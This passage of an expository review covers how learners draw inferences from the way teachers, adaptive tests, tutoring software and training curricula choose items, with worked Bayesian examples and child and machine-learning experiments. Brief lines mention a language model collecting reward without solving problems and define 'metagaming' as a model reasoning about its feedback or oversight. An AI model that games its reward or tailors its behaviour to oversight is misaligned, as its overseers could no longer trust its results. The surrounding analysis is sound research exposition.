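# When Learners Model Their Teachers: Evidence from Machine Teaching, Tutoring and Adaptive Testing

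## How the choice of items informs the learner

Teachers, tests and training programs seldom present material at random. A person or program chooses each example, exercise or question based on what the teacher wants to convey and often on how the learner has done so far. A learner can therefore draw conclusions from the choice as well as from the material itself. These conclusions can speed learning or mislead the learner, and they can also show the learner how to earn marks without learning much.

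An item is one example, exercise, test question or training problem. The selection policy is the rule a teacher, test or data pipeline uses to choose the next item. The learner may be a person or a computer program. Most of the evidence on how learners interpret selection policies comes from four settings.

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the target concept or model designs training data to lead a particular learner to it. The teacher looks for a set of items that is small or easy to provide. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) describe uses such as a geologist picking rock samples for students and an attacker sending misleading emails to a spam filter.

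Tutoring software gives a student tasks, such as algebra problems, and responds to the work with feedback and hints. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn describes it as two nested loops. The outer loop chooses the next task, and the inner loop handles the steps within a task.

A computerized adaptive test (CAT) chooses each question based on the test taker's answers so far, so it can measure ability with fewer questions than a fixed test. The NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses, works this way. The SAT, a college admission test, adapts one block of questions at a time.

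In machine learning, a curriculum is a way of ordering or sampling training problems. Curricula traditionally progress from simple to difficult problems, but now often adapt to the learner's current success rate. For example, in *Actor-Curator*, Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to choose the mathematics and logic problems used to train a language model.

### The selection loop

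In each of these settings, teaching or testing can run as a loop. The selection policy picks an item, the learner answers, and the policy updates its estimate of the learner before picking the next item.

Adaptive tests show the steps most plainly, and Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) set them out in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*. A measurement model takes all the answers so far and computes the ability level that best accounts for them. A selection algorithm then searches the question bank for the most useful question at that level, commonly one that the examinee has about an even chance of getting right. The examinee answers, the program computes a new estimate, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. If $\hat\theta_t$ is the ability estimate after $t$ answers, the next question is

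$$q_{t+1} = \arg\max_{q} V(q, \hat\theta_t),$$

where $V$ is the value of question $q$ for an examinee at that level, for instance how much the answer would reveal about the examinee's ability.

In the video *The NCLEX Uses Computer Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which runs the exam, illustrates this with example numbers. On a scale from −3 to 3, the first question is at 0. A right answer moves the ability estimate to about 0.5, with a wide margin of error, and the second question comes from around that level. Each answer narrows the margin. The exam can end with a result after 85 questions and has at most 150.

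The formula also shows why an examinee can learn from the loop. The question depends on the estimate, so anyone who can judge how hard the question is can infer something about the estimate.

A learner can infer more from the choice of items when that choice depends more on the learner's own record. Some tutoring software, as VanLehn explains, assigns tasks in a fixed sequence, so the student can't learn anything about the last answer from the next task. Other software uses mastery learning, which means that it keeps assigning tasks from one unit until the student has mastered that unit. If this software assigns another exercise from a unit on fractions, the student can infer that it has not yet classified fractions as mastered.

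### What a learner can infer

The most basic thing a learner can infer from the choice of items is what the teacher is teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both correct, and drawing numbers at random from a finite list, putting each one back after the draw, would produce them equally often. But {2, 2, 2} suggests that the lesson is about the number 2, so a helpful teacher would avoid it. A learner who sees 2, 18 and 202 can also reason that, although "any whole number" fits all three examples, a teacher who meant that would probably have included an odd one.

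Items can also reveal whether the learner's last answer was right. The NCLEX gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. A candidate who finds the next question noticeably easier therefore has some reason to suspect a mistake, even without feedback on the screen. This clue depends on how well the candidate can judge difficulty, and it weakens as the test's estimate of ability settles and the difficulty of the questions changes less.

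A learner may also work out how its answers change later items. The flashcard program Anki shows this directly. After looking at the answer, the user presses one of four buttons: Again, Hard, Good or Easy. According to the program's manual, Anki's *Studying*, each button shows when the card will come back. A user who wants fewer reviews next week can therefore choose a button by the return time it shows, regardless of what they remembered.

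Finally, learners can infer from the choice of items what the grader rewards. Gibbs (2014), in *Students are selectively negligent, and successful students neglect the right stuff*, describes university students who saw from past papers that an exam asked for four answers out of eight, on a course with eight main topics, and dropped half the course at the outset. Some took a teacher for a beer in the hope of a hint about the exam. Researchers called these students cue-seeking. Cue-conscious students noticed hints when a teacher dropped them, and cue-deaf students missed them. The labels are useful for describing behavior but are little guide to how common each kind is. Joughin (2010), in *The hidden curriculum revisited*, points out that they come from a study of 30 final-year law students at one selective university. In language models, reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story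 of the task is called metagaming.

### Selection policy and grading policy

Anki's buttons show a rule for which card appears when. The students with their past papers were trying to work out a grading policy, the rule that determines what score or reward an answer earns. The two rules are easy to confuse because they often use the same answers.

The SAT uses a student's answers both to select later questions and to compute the score. Each section has two modules, and College Board's *What is Digital SAT Adaptive Testing?* explains that performance on the first decides whether the second will be harder or easier on average. The section score depends on the answers in both modules, and according to College Board's *How Scores Are Calculated*, a student neither gains nor loses merely by seeing the harder or the easier set. However, a couple of wrong answers in the first module put the top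 section score of 800 out of reach, even if the student gets everything right in the second. A student who fails the first module on purpose gets easier questions, but the wrong answers lower the score.

A learner can notice a real pattern in how a test gives out questions and still misread it as a sign of their result. NCSBN's NCLEX video addresses the belief that a friend whose exam stopped at the minimum length must have failed. According to NCSBN's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the exam stops early once the program can tell with 95% certainty which side of the pass mark the candidate is on. A short exam therefore means the decision was easy, whether the candidate passed or failed.

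Different parties can control the grading and the choice of items. In Anki, the user grades the answer and the software only schedules the cards. In the training system that Gu and colleagues built, a fixed reward model scores each of the language model's solutions between 0 and 1, while a separate network, the curator, picks the problems. The curator affects the language model only by choosing its data. The language model also affects the curator, which learns from how much the model's scores improve on the problems it was given. A language model that found a way to collect reward without solving the problems would therefore also change which problems it received next.

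### Prior, likelihood and posterior

How far should a learner change its mind when an item arrives? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which has three parts. The prior is how plausible each hypothesis was before the item came. The likelihood is how probable it would be to receive this item if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is how plausible the hypothesis is afterwards: multiply prior by likelihood for every hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $x$,

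$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(x \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The selection policy enters through the likelihood, since the chance of receiving a particular item depends on who chose it and how.

Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) describe a case in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*. Someone hears that dogs and wolves produce a substance called leptine and wonders which animals produce it. The six candidate groups are canines, bears, placental mammals, kangaroos and their relatives, marsupials, and all mammals, each with a prior of 1/6. The learner can immediately rule out bears, kangaroos and marsupials, because none of them includes dogs.

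Suppose dogs and wolves were picked by chance, without regard to whether they produce leptine. The evidence is then equally probable under the three remaining groups, and each has a posterior of 1/3. Now suppose a helpful teacher drew the two animals from a list of those that produce leptine. If the list holds only the 36 canine species, the chance of drawing a wolf and then a dog is 1/36 × 1/35, or about 8 in 10,000. If it holds all 5,000 mammals, the chance is about 4 in 100 million. The evidence is almost 20,000 times more probable under "canines" than under "all mammals", and "canines" has a posterior above 99%.

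The dogs and wolves are the same in both cases. Psychologists call the chance draw weak sampling and the draw from the list strong sampling. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* (Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues, 2021) also describes pedagogical sampling, in which the teacher picks the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right concept and the learner assumes the teacher has done so. Each therefore reasons about the other.

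### Three kinds of learner

A policy for selecting items can shape a learner that doesn't know the policy exists. Suppose a radiology teacher makes a practice set in which half the scans show a tumour, because trainees need practice on rare cases. Without thinking about it, the teacher also alternates scans with and without tumours.

One trainee realises that the teacher enriched the set with tumours, so studies what they look like and ignores how often they turn up. This learner represents the policy, meaning that it has some model of how the teacher picks items. If it uses that model to update its beliefs about the subject, it is a teacher-aware learner. It could also use the model to get marks, for instance by working out that the items alternate and answering accordingly.

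Another trainee takes the scans at face value and leaves the course expecting tumours in half of all patients. The selection policy has biased this trainee's beliefs, but the trainee has no model of the policy. A literal learner uses only the content of an item and ignores why someone chose it. Most machine learners are literal. Zhu and colleagues note that the typical learner in machine teaching treats its data as independent draws from one fixed source. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) likewise describes curriculum learning as a setting where the teacher optimises the sequence and the learner does not reason about the teaching. The spam filter is also a literal learner. An attacker who knows its algorithm can shift its threshold with specially written emails, even if the filter has no model of an attacker.

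Even a literal learner has some kind of likelihood. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* urges modellers to attend to the sampling assumptions implicit in their models, whether those models use rules or associative weights. A literal learner's sampling assumption is built into its algorithm, so telling the learner something different about its data does not change that assumption.

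The remaining trainee has fallen into the habit of alternating between "tumour" and "clear" because it keeps working. The trainee need not have any view about the teacher or any false belief about patients. Tutoring software gives students many chances to form such habits. VanLehn mentions students who guess rapidly until the software marks a step correct, and the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high schools, gives a hint after two wrong steps in a row. Education researchers call exploiting software in this way gaming the system, and it looks the same whether students have worked out the rule or are just repeating what worked before. VanLehn recalls suspecting, as a volunteer tutor in college, that some students were playing dumb to get the solution, but their behaviour alone could not show that they had planned it.

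### Telling them apart

The most direct test changes what the learner believes about the policy and keeps the items the same. The experimenter tells some trainees that the scans came from ordinary patients and others that the teacher enriched the set with tumour cases. A trainee who represents the policy will give a tumour rate that depends on which account they heard. The one who absorbed the bias will expect tumours in half of patients either way, and the one with the habit will keep alternating.

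In an experiment by Hayes and colleagues, all participants judged the same six target arguments about which living things share a property. One group read that the experimenters had deliberately chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of living things with that property, while the other read that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. To make these stories believable, the researchers also gave the groups different filler questions, so the story was not the only difference between them. A stricter test would change only the story, although Hayes and colleagues note that cover stories alone have been less effective at shifting people's assumptions.

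To separate absorbed bias from habit, the experimenter must change the items but keep the story the same. If the practice set changes from one tumour in two items to one in ten, the literal trainee's expectation follows the new rate. If the mix stays the same but the order becomes random, the alternating trainee's score falls sharply, while the literal trainee's should hardly change. A trainee who used the alternation deliberately would also score worse after the shuffle, so it helps to announce it beforehand. Someone who understood the pattern can then drop it at once, whereas a habit is likely to persist through a run of errors.

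These tests are less conclusive when the announcement has no effect, because the learner may be unable to use it or may not have believed it. Hayes and colleagues included an attention check that asked participants to find the largest number in a sequence, which shows that they were reading but not that they believed what they were told. One learner can also combine the kinds. For example, a trainee who knows that the teacher enriched the practice set with tumours may still report too many on the ward.

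## Why a chosen example says more than a random one

A learner can infer something even from an example drawn at random from everything a concept covers, as with the wolf and the dog. The learner can infer more from an example chosen by a helpful teacher, because the learner can also draw conclusions from the examples the teacher could have given and didn't.

Even infants are sensitive to how someone picks a sample. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a study by Xu and Denison in which infants watched a person take balls from a bin. An unlikely draw surprised the infants when the person wore a blindfold, but much less when the person could see into the bin and choose.

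### Teacher and learner reasoning about each other

Shafto and Goodman first proposed a mathematical model of this kind of reasoning in 2008. In the fuller version by Shafto and colleagues, it has two equations. The first describes a teacher who wants to convey a concept $h$ and chooses data $d$, which can be one example or several:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

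The more strongly an example would make the learner believe in the right concept, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to": the teacher computes this value for every available example and rescales the results to add up to one. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chooses in this way:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

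The number $\alpha$ sets how selective the teacher is. At $\alpha = 0$, the teacher is equally likely to pick any example that fits the concept. At $\alpha = 1$, the probability of picking an example is proportional to how strongly it would make the learner believe the concept. As $\alpha$ grows further, the teacher comes to use only the best examples. Always using the best example works only if the teacher knows exactly what the learner believes and how the learner reasons. A teacher who is unsure does better by varying the choice among several good examples.

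Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who makes no effort to help, work out what a learner would conclude from that teacher's examples, work out which examples a helpful teacher would give that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The result depends on the starting point, because the equations usually have more than one solution. Some solutions are useless to an outsider. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) points out that two neural networks trained together can settle on a private code. Shafto and colleagues therefore start from random sampling. They use weak sampling if the teacher can also show things outside the concept, and strong sampling if the teacher can't.

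### Two concepts and one example

Suppose a new word means either apples only, $\{a\}$, or both apples and bananas, $\{a, b\}$, and the learner finds the two meanings equally plausible. Someone holds up an apple and says the word applies to it. How confident should the learner be that the word means apples only?

Suppose the speaker chose the fruit by tossing a coin, without regard to the word, which is called weak sampling. An apple would then have a chance of 1/2 under either meaning, so the posterior for $\{a\}$ would stay at 1/2.

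Under strong sampling, the speaker draws at random from the fruits that the word covers. If the word means apples only, the speaker is certain to hold up an apple. If it covers both fruits, the chance is 1/2. The equal priors cancel, so

$$P(\{a\} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + 1/2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Now let the speaker be a helpful teacher with $\alpha = 1$ who expects the learner to reason in this way. If the word covers both fruits, an apple would leave the learner with a belief of only 1/3 in the right meaning, while a banana would settle the matter. The teacher chooses in proportion to these two numbers:

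$$P_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid \{a, b\}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

A teacher whose word means apples only still has nothing but apples to show. A learner who knows all this concludes

$$P(\{a\} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + 1/4} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

In the second round, the teacher accounts for the learner's greater suspicion. After seeing an apple, the learner would now give "apples and bananas" a probability of only 1/5, so a teacher who means "apples and bananas" would show an apple with probability (1/5)/(1/5 + 1) = 1/6. The learner's posterior for "apples only" then rises to 1/(1 + 1/6) = 6/7.

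| How the learner thinks the apple was chosen | Chance of an apple if the word means $\{a\}$ | Chance of an apple if it means $\{a, b\}$ | Posterior for $\{a\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the word | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At random from what the word covers | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| By a helpful teacher, one round | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| By a helpful teacher, two rounds | 1 | 1/6 | 6/7 |

After $n$ rounds, the posterior probability that the word means only apples is $(2n+2)/(2n+3)$, which approaches 1. In the limit, a teacher whose word covers both fruits never holds up an apple, so a learner who sees one can conclude that the word means only apples.

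A choosier teacher has much the same effect as more rounds. With $\alpha = 2$, the teacher of $\{a, b\}$ would show an apple with probability (1/9)/(1/9 + 1) = 1/10, and one round raises the learner's confidence to 10/11. With $\alpha = 1$, reaching that level takes four rounds. We therefore can't tell from a learner's confidence whether the learner has reasoned through many rounds or expects a very choosy teacher.

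The learner also has to know what else the teacher could have shown. Suppose the teacher can also show a banana and say that the word does not apply to it. Then a teacher whose word means only apples has a decisive example too. If the reasoning starts from weak sampling, both kinds of teacher are equally likely to show an apple instead of their decisive banana, so the posterior stays at 1/2 after any number of rounds of reasoning.

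### How people choose examples

People's choices of examples roughly match these equations. Shafto and colleagues tested this with 73 university students. A student in the role of teacher saw a rectangle on a square board and clicked on points to help someone else guess where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of the points outside were close to its boundary. Random clicks would have spread the inside points evenly over the rectangle.

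A learner needs far fewer examples when a teacher chooses them. To be certain of a rectangle from labelled points alone, a learner needs six particular points, four just outside the edges and two at opposite corners. Picking points at random could take a long time to produce all six. A learner who trusts the teacher to mark opposite corners can make a good guess from those two points.

The students acting as learners behaved as if they knew this. When the researchers told them that a teacher had picked two points inside the rectangle, they tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners. Students in a comparison group, who picked the points themselves and only learned whether each was inside, showed no such tendency. But the two groups also saw points in different places, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers separated the two factors in another experiment,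 on lines of different lengths, by varying both how they picked the examples and what they told learners about the picking. They conclude from all their experiments that learners draw stronger conclusions than the examples alone would justify when they know a teacher is helping them.

People can make these inferences without working through rounds of "the teacher thinks that I think". Shafto and colleagues stress that their equations describe the result of the reasoning, which people could also reach by a shortcut. For instance, someone who has just played the teacher may remember which examples seemed good.

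Teachers also adapt their actions when they teach by demonstration. In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals, and the researchers told them which goal held the reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and others earned one based on how well a partner who didn't know the goal did after watching their moves. Some goals had two equally short routes, one of which looked for longer as if it led to a different goal. People showing a partner the goal took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. They did this even though reaching the goal would reveal it anyway.

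People who were showing also did something the model had not predicted. On the way to the third goal, where neither route was clearer, they changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the others. Evidently, a simple version of the equations leaves out some of real teachers' ideas about what will be clear to a learner.

*Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) examined a harder subject. In the study, 39 people, most of them without programming experience, taught regular expressions, which are patterns that a string of characters either matches or doesn't. One rule was "exactly five digits", and another was that the string must be in square brackets. The teachers could write as many examples as they liked, and wrote between 1 and 13 per rule. They often gave a matching string first and then changed it slightly so that it no longer matched. One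 wrote "[dog]" as a match and "dog" as a non-match, then did the same with "cat" and "123". Such pairs show exactly what separates a match from a non-match. The teachers of rectangles had not paired their points in this way, so a model of good teaching in one subject may not apply to another. The teachers of regular expressions mislabeled 6.6% of their examples on average.

### What a learner gains by knowing

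Well-chosen examples help even a learner who doesn't know that someone chose them. In the second experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 58 participants moved through a grid with tiles in three colours. They knew which colours were harmless and which cost points. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who were showing it made detours over the harmless coloured tiles and sometimes went back and forth between them. The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which infers what someone values from how they act. The program assumed that everyone was just doing the task, but it still learned the value of the tiles better from the people who were showing.

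To test the effect of taking the teacher into account, Ouyang and Frank gave two programs the same examples, written by human teachers. The literal learner treated the examples as strings that had been drawn at random and then labelled. The teacher-aware learner used one round of the reasoning above to calculate how likely a helpful teacher would be to give this set of examples under each possible rule. Both chose among three candidate rules. In the largest case, the literal learner gave the right rule a probability of 0.25 and the teacher-aware learner gave it 0.8.

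The size of that gap may partly reflect the setup. Guessing evenly among the three rules would give each a probability of about 0.33, so the literal learner did worse than chance. Both programs started with a preference for short expressions, which may have pulled the literal learner towards a wrong rule. The setting also favoured the teacher-aware learner. It had only three rules to consider, and its model of the teacher came from sets of examples that people had written for those rules. A practical program would have to search a vast number of possible rules and example sets, and model the teacher anew for each one.

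The teacher-aware learner generally did better in the settings Ouyang and Frank tried, but it had no advantage at $\alpha = 1$. They suspect that human teachers are more selective than $\alpha = 1$ implies. In the rectangle game, Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout, and their model fitted well. The two results are compatible because extra rounds of reasoning can make up for a lower $\alpha$, as in the apples and bananas example. Shafto and colleagues ran the reasoning until it settled, while Ouyang and Frank stopped after one round.

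A learner that relies on a helpful teacher may also be harmed more by an unhelpful one. Ouyang and Frank warn that wrongly labelled examples could especially harm a learner that expects every example to be well chosen.

### Silence as evidence

A learner who knows that the teacher is helpful may miss something even when everything the teacher shows is true. Suppose someone who knows a toy well shows a child how to make it squeak, and stops there. If the toy could also light up, the child would expect a helpful teacher to show that too, so the child can take the end of the lesson as a sign that there is nothing else to find. A child who made the toy squeak by accident would have no reason to think so.

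Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this with 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. They built a toy with four hidden functions out of coloured pipes. One tube squeaked when pulled, a button inside another tube turned on a light, a pad played music, and another part held a mirror that reversed the child's face.

In the taught group, the experimenter said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," and pulled the tube twice to make it squeak. A second group saw and heard the same, but the experimenter then stopped, saying she had forgotten to write something down and had to do it right away. For a third group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. The experimenter then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out how it worked.

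| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Functions found, not counting the squeak (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The most informative comparison is between the taught children and those whose lesson was interrupted. Both groups had the same friendly adult and heard the same words and the same squeak, but the interrupted group had a reason to think that the adult might have gone on to show more. They found nearly twice as many of the other functions as the taught children did. This is hard to explain if children just copy whatever an adult draws their attention to. But the statistical test compared the taught group with the other three groups combined, so it doesn't establish that the taught group differed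 from each of them separately.

The taught children also spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaking tube, compared with 53% after an interrupted lesson and 38% after an apparent accident. In the first minute of play, they had already tried fewer kinds of action than any other group, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain why they tried fewer things overall.

A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether the lesson has to be addressed to the child. Some children received the lesson themselves, while others watched the experimenter give it to another child or to their own parent. The rest watched her play with the squeaker for her own enjoyment. In the model, a teacher chooses examples to suit what the pupil already believes, so an onlooker can learn from what the teacher leaves out only if the onlooker and the pupil have similar knowledge. Consistent with this, children who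 had watched another child's lesson tried 3.94 kinds of action on average, close to the 3.13 of those who had received the lesson. Children who had watched their parent's lesson tried 5.31, about as many as those who had seen no lesson (5.13).

Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the children might just have paid less attention to a lesson for a parent than to one for an unfamiliar child. They think this is unlikely because the two groups were equally likely to learn how to make the squeak.

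The children's inference was reasonable but wrong, because the experimenters had deliberately hidden most of what the toy could do. A well-informed teacher with enough time would have shown all four functions and left little to discover. Such an inference does more harm when the teacher knows only part of the subject, or when nobody yet knows what there is to find. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that in these cases the teacher could let learners explore first and teach them afterwards.

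### How well the toy experiment has held up

Other researchers have repeated the finding, though not every part of it. Shneidman and colleagues carried out a direct replication in 2016. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) reports that the effect also appears in toddlers and in children from cultures where adults rarely teach explicitly.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a new toy that also had four functions. Children given a complete lesson tried 4.44 kinds of action, compared with 6.16 after an interrupted lesson, so the main effect was present. But they played for just as long as the other children. They also found fewer further functions (0.72 compared with 1.34), though the planned comparison of the taught group with the three other experimental groups narrowly missed the strict threshold for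 significance. The difference between the taught group and children who had seen no demonstration was significant.

Playing time is the weakest part of the original result. It didn't differ between groups in the second experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues either, and in the first, the taught children played only 14 seconds less than those who had seen the apparent accident. The effect on how many different things children try is much more consistent.

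Zsoldos and Király also tested a group of children who explored the toy on their own until they found one function. Only then did the adult say, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children then tried 5.75 kinds of action, not significantly fewer than children who had seen no demonstration. The adult had confirmed that the function mattered but had not chosen it, so the absence of other functions up to that point was weak evidence that the toy had no others. The adult's words may still have had some effect. When the researchers pooled the groups, children who heard that sentence tried somewhat fewer things than children who didn't, regardless of who had found the function.

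Teachers may also be able to pass on the important information without reducing exploration by asking open-ended questions instead of telling learners directly. Zsoldos and Király cite earlier work by Yu, Landrum and colleagues that found this effect.

One study, *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning* (Bass, Colantonio and colleagues, 2025), moved the task online for children aged three to seven and did not find the expected difference in exploration. Each child watched two videos at home, one of a deliberate lesson and one of an apparent accident, and after each video explored a virtual toy by clicking on it. Unlike in the original task, the toy was on a screen, the teacher was recorded, and every child saw both kinds of demonstration. Any of these changes could have weakened the child's impression of being taught, so the result limits where we can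 expect the effect more than it counts against the effect itself.

A child's expectations of an object also matter. In *Flexible Minds in Context*, an undergraduate thesis, Sebree (2026) showed a toy light to 220 museum visitors aged three to seven. An adult turned it on either by pressing a button or, more surprisingly, by waving a finger in the air. Children explored more after the surprising action, and more still if the adult had wondered aloud how the toy worked instead of saying how it worked. An adult's apparent knowledge may therefore matter most when the child has just seen something puzzling.

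### Learners who notice what the teacher left out

A learner who discovers that a teacher has left something out can draw weaker conclusions from what that teacher doesn't show. *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) studied this with children aged six and seven. A puppet showed one function of a toy to a pupil who didn't know it. For some children, that was all the toy could do, while others knew that it had three more functions. The demonstration was identical, but children rated the puppet about 1.1 standard deviations lower if it had left functions out.

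In a second experiment, the same puppet showed six-year-olds one function of a new toy. The children explored the toy more broadly if the puppet's earlier teaching had been incomplete. Under the model, they had revised their view of how the teacher chooses what to show, so they gave less weight to what it had not shown.

Gweon and Asaba replicated the ratings with 28 children of the same age, who watched videos of two puppet teachers, one giving a complete lesson and the other an incomplete one. These children told the teachers apart regardless of which they saw first. Children aged four and five did so only if they had seen the complete lesson first. Four-year-olds could also pick out the better teacher when asked to choose after seeing both. Gweon and Asaba think that younger children have trouble imagining the fuller lesson a teacher could have given, but can do so once they have seen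 an example. So preschoolers cut short their own exploration after an incomplete lesson at an age when they often fail to notice that the teacher is to blame.

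## Machine learners that model the teacher, and what happens when they are wrong

A program that relies on its teacher's choices can make the same mistake as these preschoolers. Engineers accept that risk because taking those choices into account can help the program learn faster.

The recursive equations for teacher and learner need a list of all the hypotheses, but a program that learns continuous numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, has no such list. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore built similar reasoning into gradient descent, the standard way to train such programs.

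### Learning from the example the teacher picked

The learner has parameters $w$, and the teacher knows the target values $w^*$. A loss $\ell(w; x, y)$ measures how far the learner's prediction for an input $x$ is from the right answer $y$. The gradient $g_w(x, y)$ is the direction in which changing $w$ raises that loss fastest. A literal learner takes a step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction.

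In each round, the teacher receives a random batch $D$ of examples and picks one. A teacher who could see the learner's current parameters $w_{t-1}$ would pick the example with the largest teaching volume:

$$TV(x,y) = -\eta^2\,\lVert g_{w_{t-1}}(x,y)\rVert^2 + 2\eta\,\langle w_{t-1} - w^*,\; g_{w_{t-1}}(x,y)\rangle.$$

This is exactly how much a literal learner's step would reduce the squared distance to the target. The second term is large when the step points towards the target, and the first term penalizes steps that overshoot it.

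Teachers usually can't see a learner's parameters. In that case, the learner reports its current output for every example in the batch. The teacher then replaces the second term with $2\eta$ times the difference between the learner's loss on the example and the loss at the target.

The teacher-aware learner doesn't know the target, but it can work out how probable the teacher's choice would be if the target were some value $w$. It assumes a softmax, a rule that turns scores into probabilities and favours the higher scores:

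$$q_w(x,y) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\widehat{TV}_w(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{(x',y')\in D}\exp\big(\beta\,\widehat{TV}_w(x',y')\big)},$$

$$\widehat{TV}_w(x,y) = -\eta^2\,\lVert g_{w_{t-1}}(x,y)\rVert^2 + 2\eta\,\big[\ell(w_{t-1};x,y) - \ell(w;x,y)\big].$$

The number $\beta$ is how choosy the learner takes the teacher to be, like $\alpha$ in the recursive equations.

The learner adds $\log q_w$ to the log-likelihood that it was already maximising. If the teacher picked $(x_t, y_t)$, the new parameters are

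$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g(x_t,y_t) - 2\beta\eta^2\big(g(x_t,y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{q}[g(x,y)]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q[g]$ is the average gradient over the batch, weighted by $q$. The last term pushes the learner further in whatever direction set the chosen example apart from the others. In practice, the learner takes the ordinary step first and computes the last term from where it lands.

### One update by hand

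Suppose the learner predicts $y = wx$, starts at $w = 0$ and should reach $w^* = 2$. The loss is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$. The batch holds two examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, whose gradients at $w = 0$ are −2 and −8.

The teaching volumes are 0.76 and 2.56, so the teacher picks $(2, 4)$. A teacher who knew only the learner's predictions would compute 0.36 and 0.96 and make the same choice. A literal learner moves to $w = 0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$.

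The teacher-aware learner also moves to 0.8 first. It then estimates the volumes as if 0.8 were the target, which gives 0.216 and 0.384. With $\beta = 10$, the softmax gives the chosen example a probability of 0.84. The gradients at 0.8 are −1.2 and −4.8, and their weighted average is about −4.23. The learner therefore ends at

$$w = 0.8 - 2(10)(0.1)^2(-4.8 + 4.23) \approx 0.91.$$

The learner needed the right answer to the example the teacher did not choose, so it had more data than the literal learner. But a learner that averaged the two gradients would have moved only to 0.5.

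With a single parameter, the extra push has the same effect as a longer step, but with many parameters it also changes the step's direction.

### How much faster it learns

Yuan and colleagues compared the two learners on regression, classification and inverse reinforcement learning. The regression tasks included learning to score algebraic equations by how simplified they were. For classification, the learner learned the last layer of an image-recognition network with up to 200 classes. In inverse reinforcement learning, it inferred the reward in each square of an 8 × 8 grid from demonstrated moves.

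The results are learning curves, with no single speed-up factor. The teacher-aware learner had converged within 2,000 steps. In most tasks, the literal learner had made only limited progress by then, even though its teacher chose examples by the same rule. The teacher-aware learner kept an advantage even when it could compare the chosen example with only one other from the batch of 20. Extra data doesn't explain the advantage, because a learner that averaged over the whole batch did about as well as one that used a single random example.

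Longer steps might explain some of the improvement. All the methods used the same learning rate of 0.001, and the researchers tuned only $\beta$. In one image task, the multiplier on the extra term started at 100 times the learning rate, although the difference it multiplies can be small. A literal learner with a tuned learning rate would have been a stronger comparison.

The researchers also prove that, for a large enough $\beta$, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a step as the literal one. The proof requires the teacher's choice to also rank first by the learner's own estimate and to be more useful than the runner-up. A teacher who chooses differently can break both conditions.

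Twenty university students then taught both learners which squares of a 5 × 5 map were good or bad. At each step they saw the learner's current beliefs and picked the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better than the other learner on all five maps, although not as well as it had with a machine teacher. When a program that picked arrows at random replaced the students, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more.

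A learner can also benefit from modelling an unhelpful teacher. In another test, the teacher always chose the least useful example. A literal learner barely improved, but a learner with a negative $\beta$, which expects such choices, learned steadily. It succeeded because the researchers had given it the right model of the teacher by flipping the sign of $\beta$.

### Steering a learner that asks the questions

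Some learners choose their own items, and the teacher can only answer. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which give rewards. The options were 100 words, and the program had to find a target word by asking whether other words were relevant to it.

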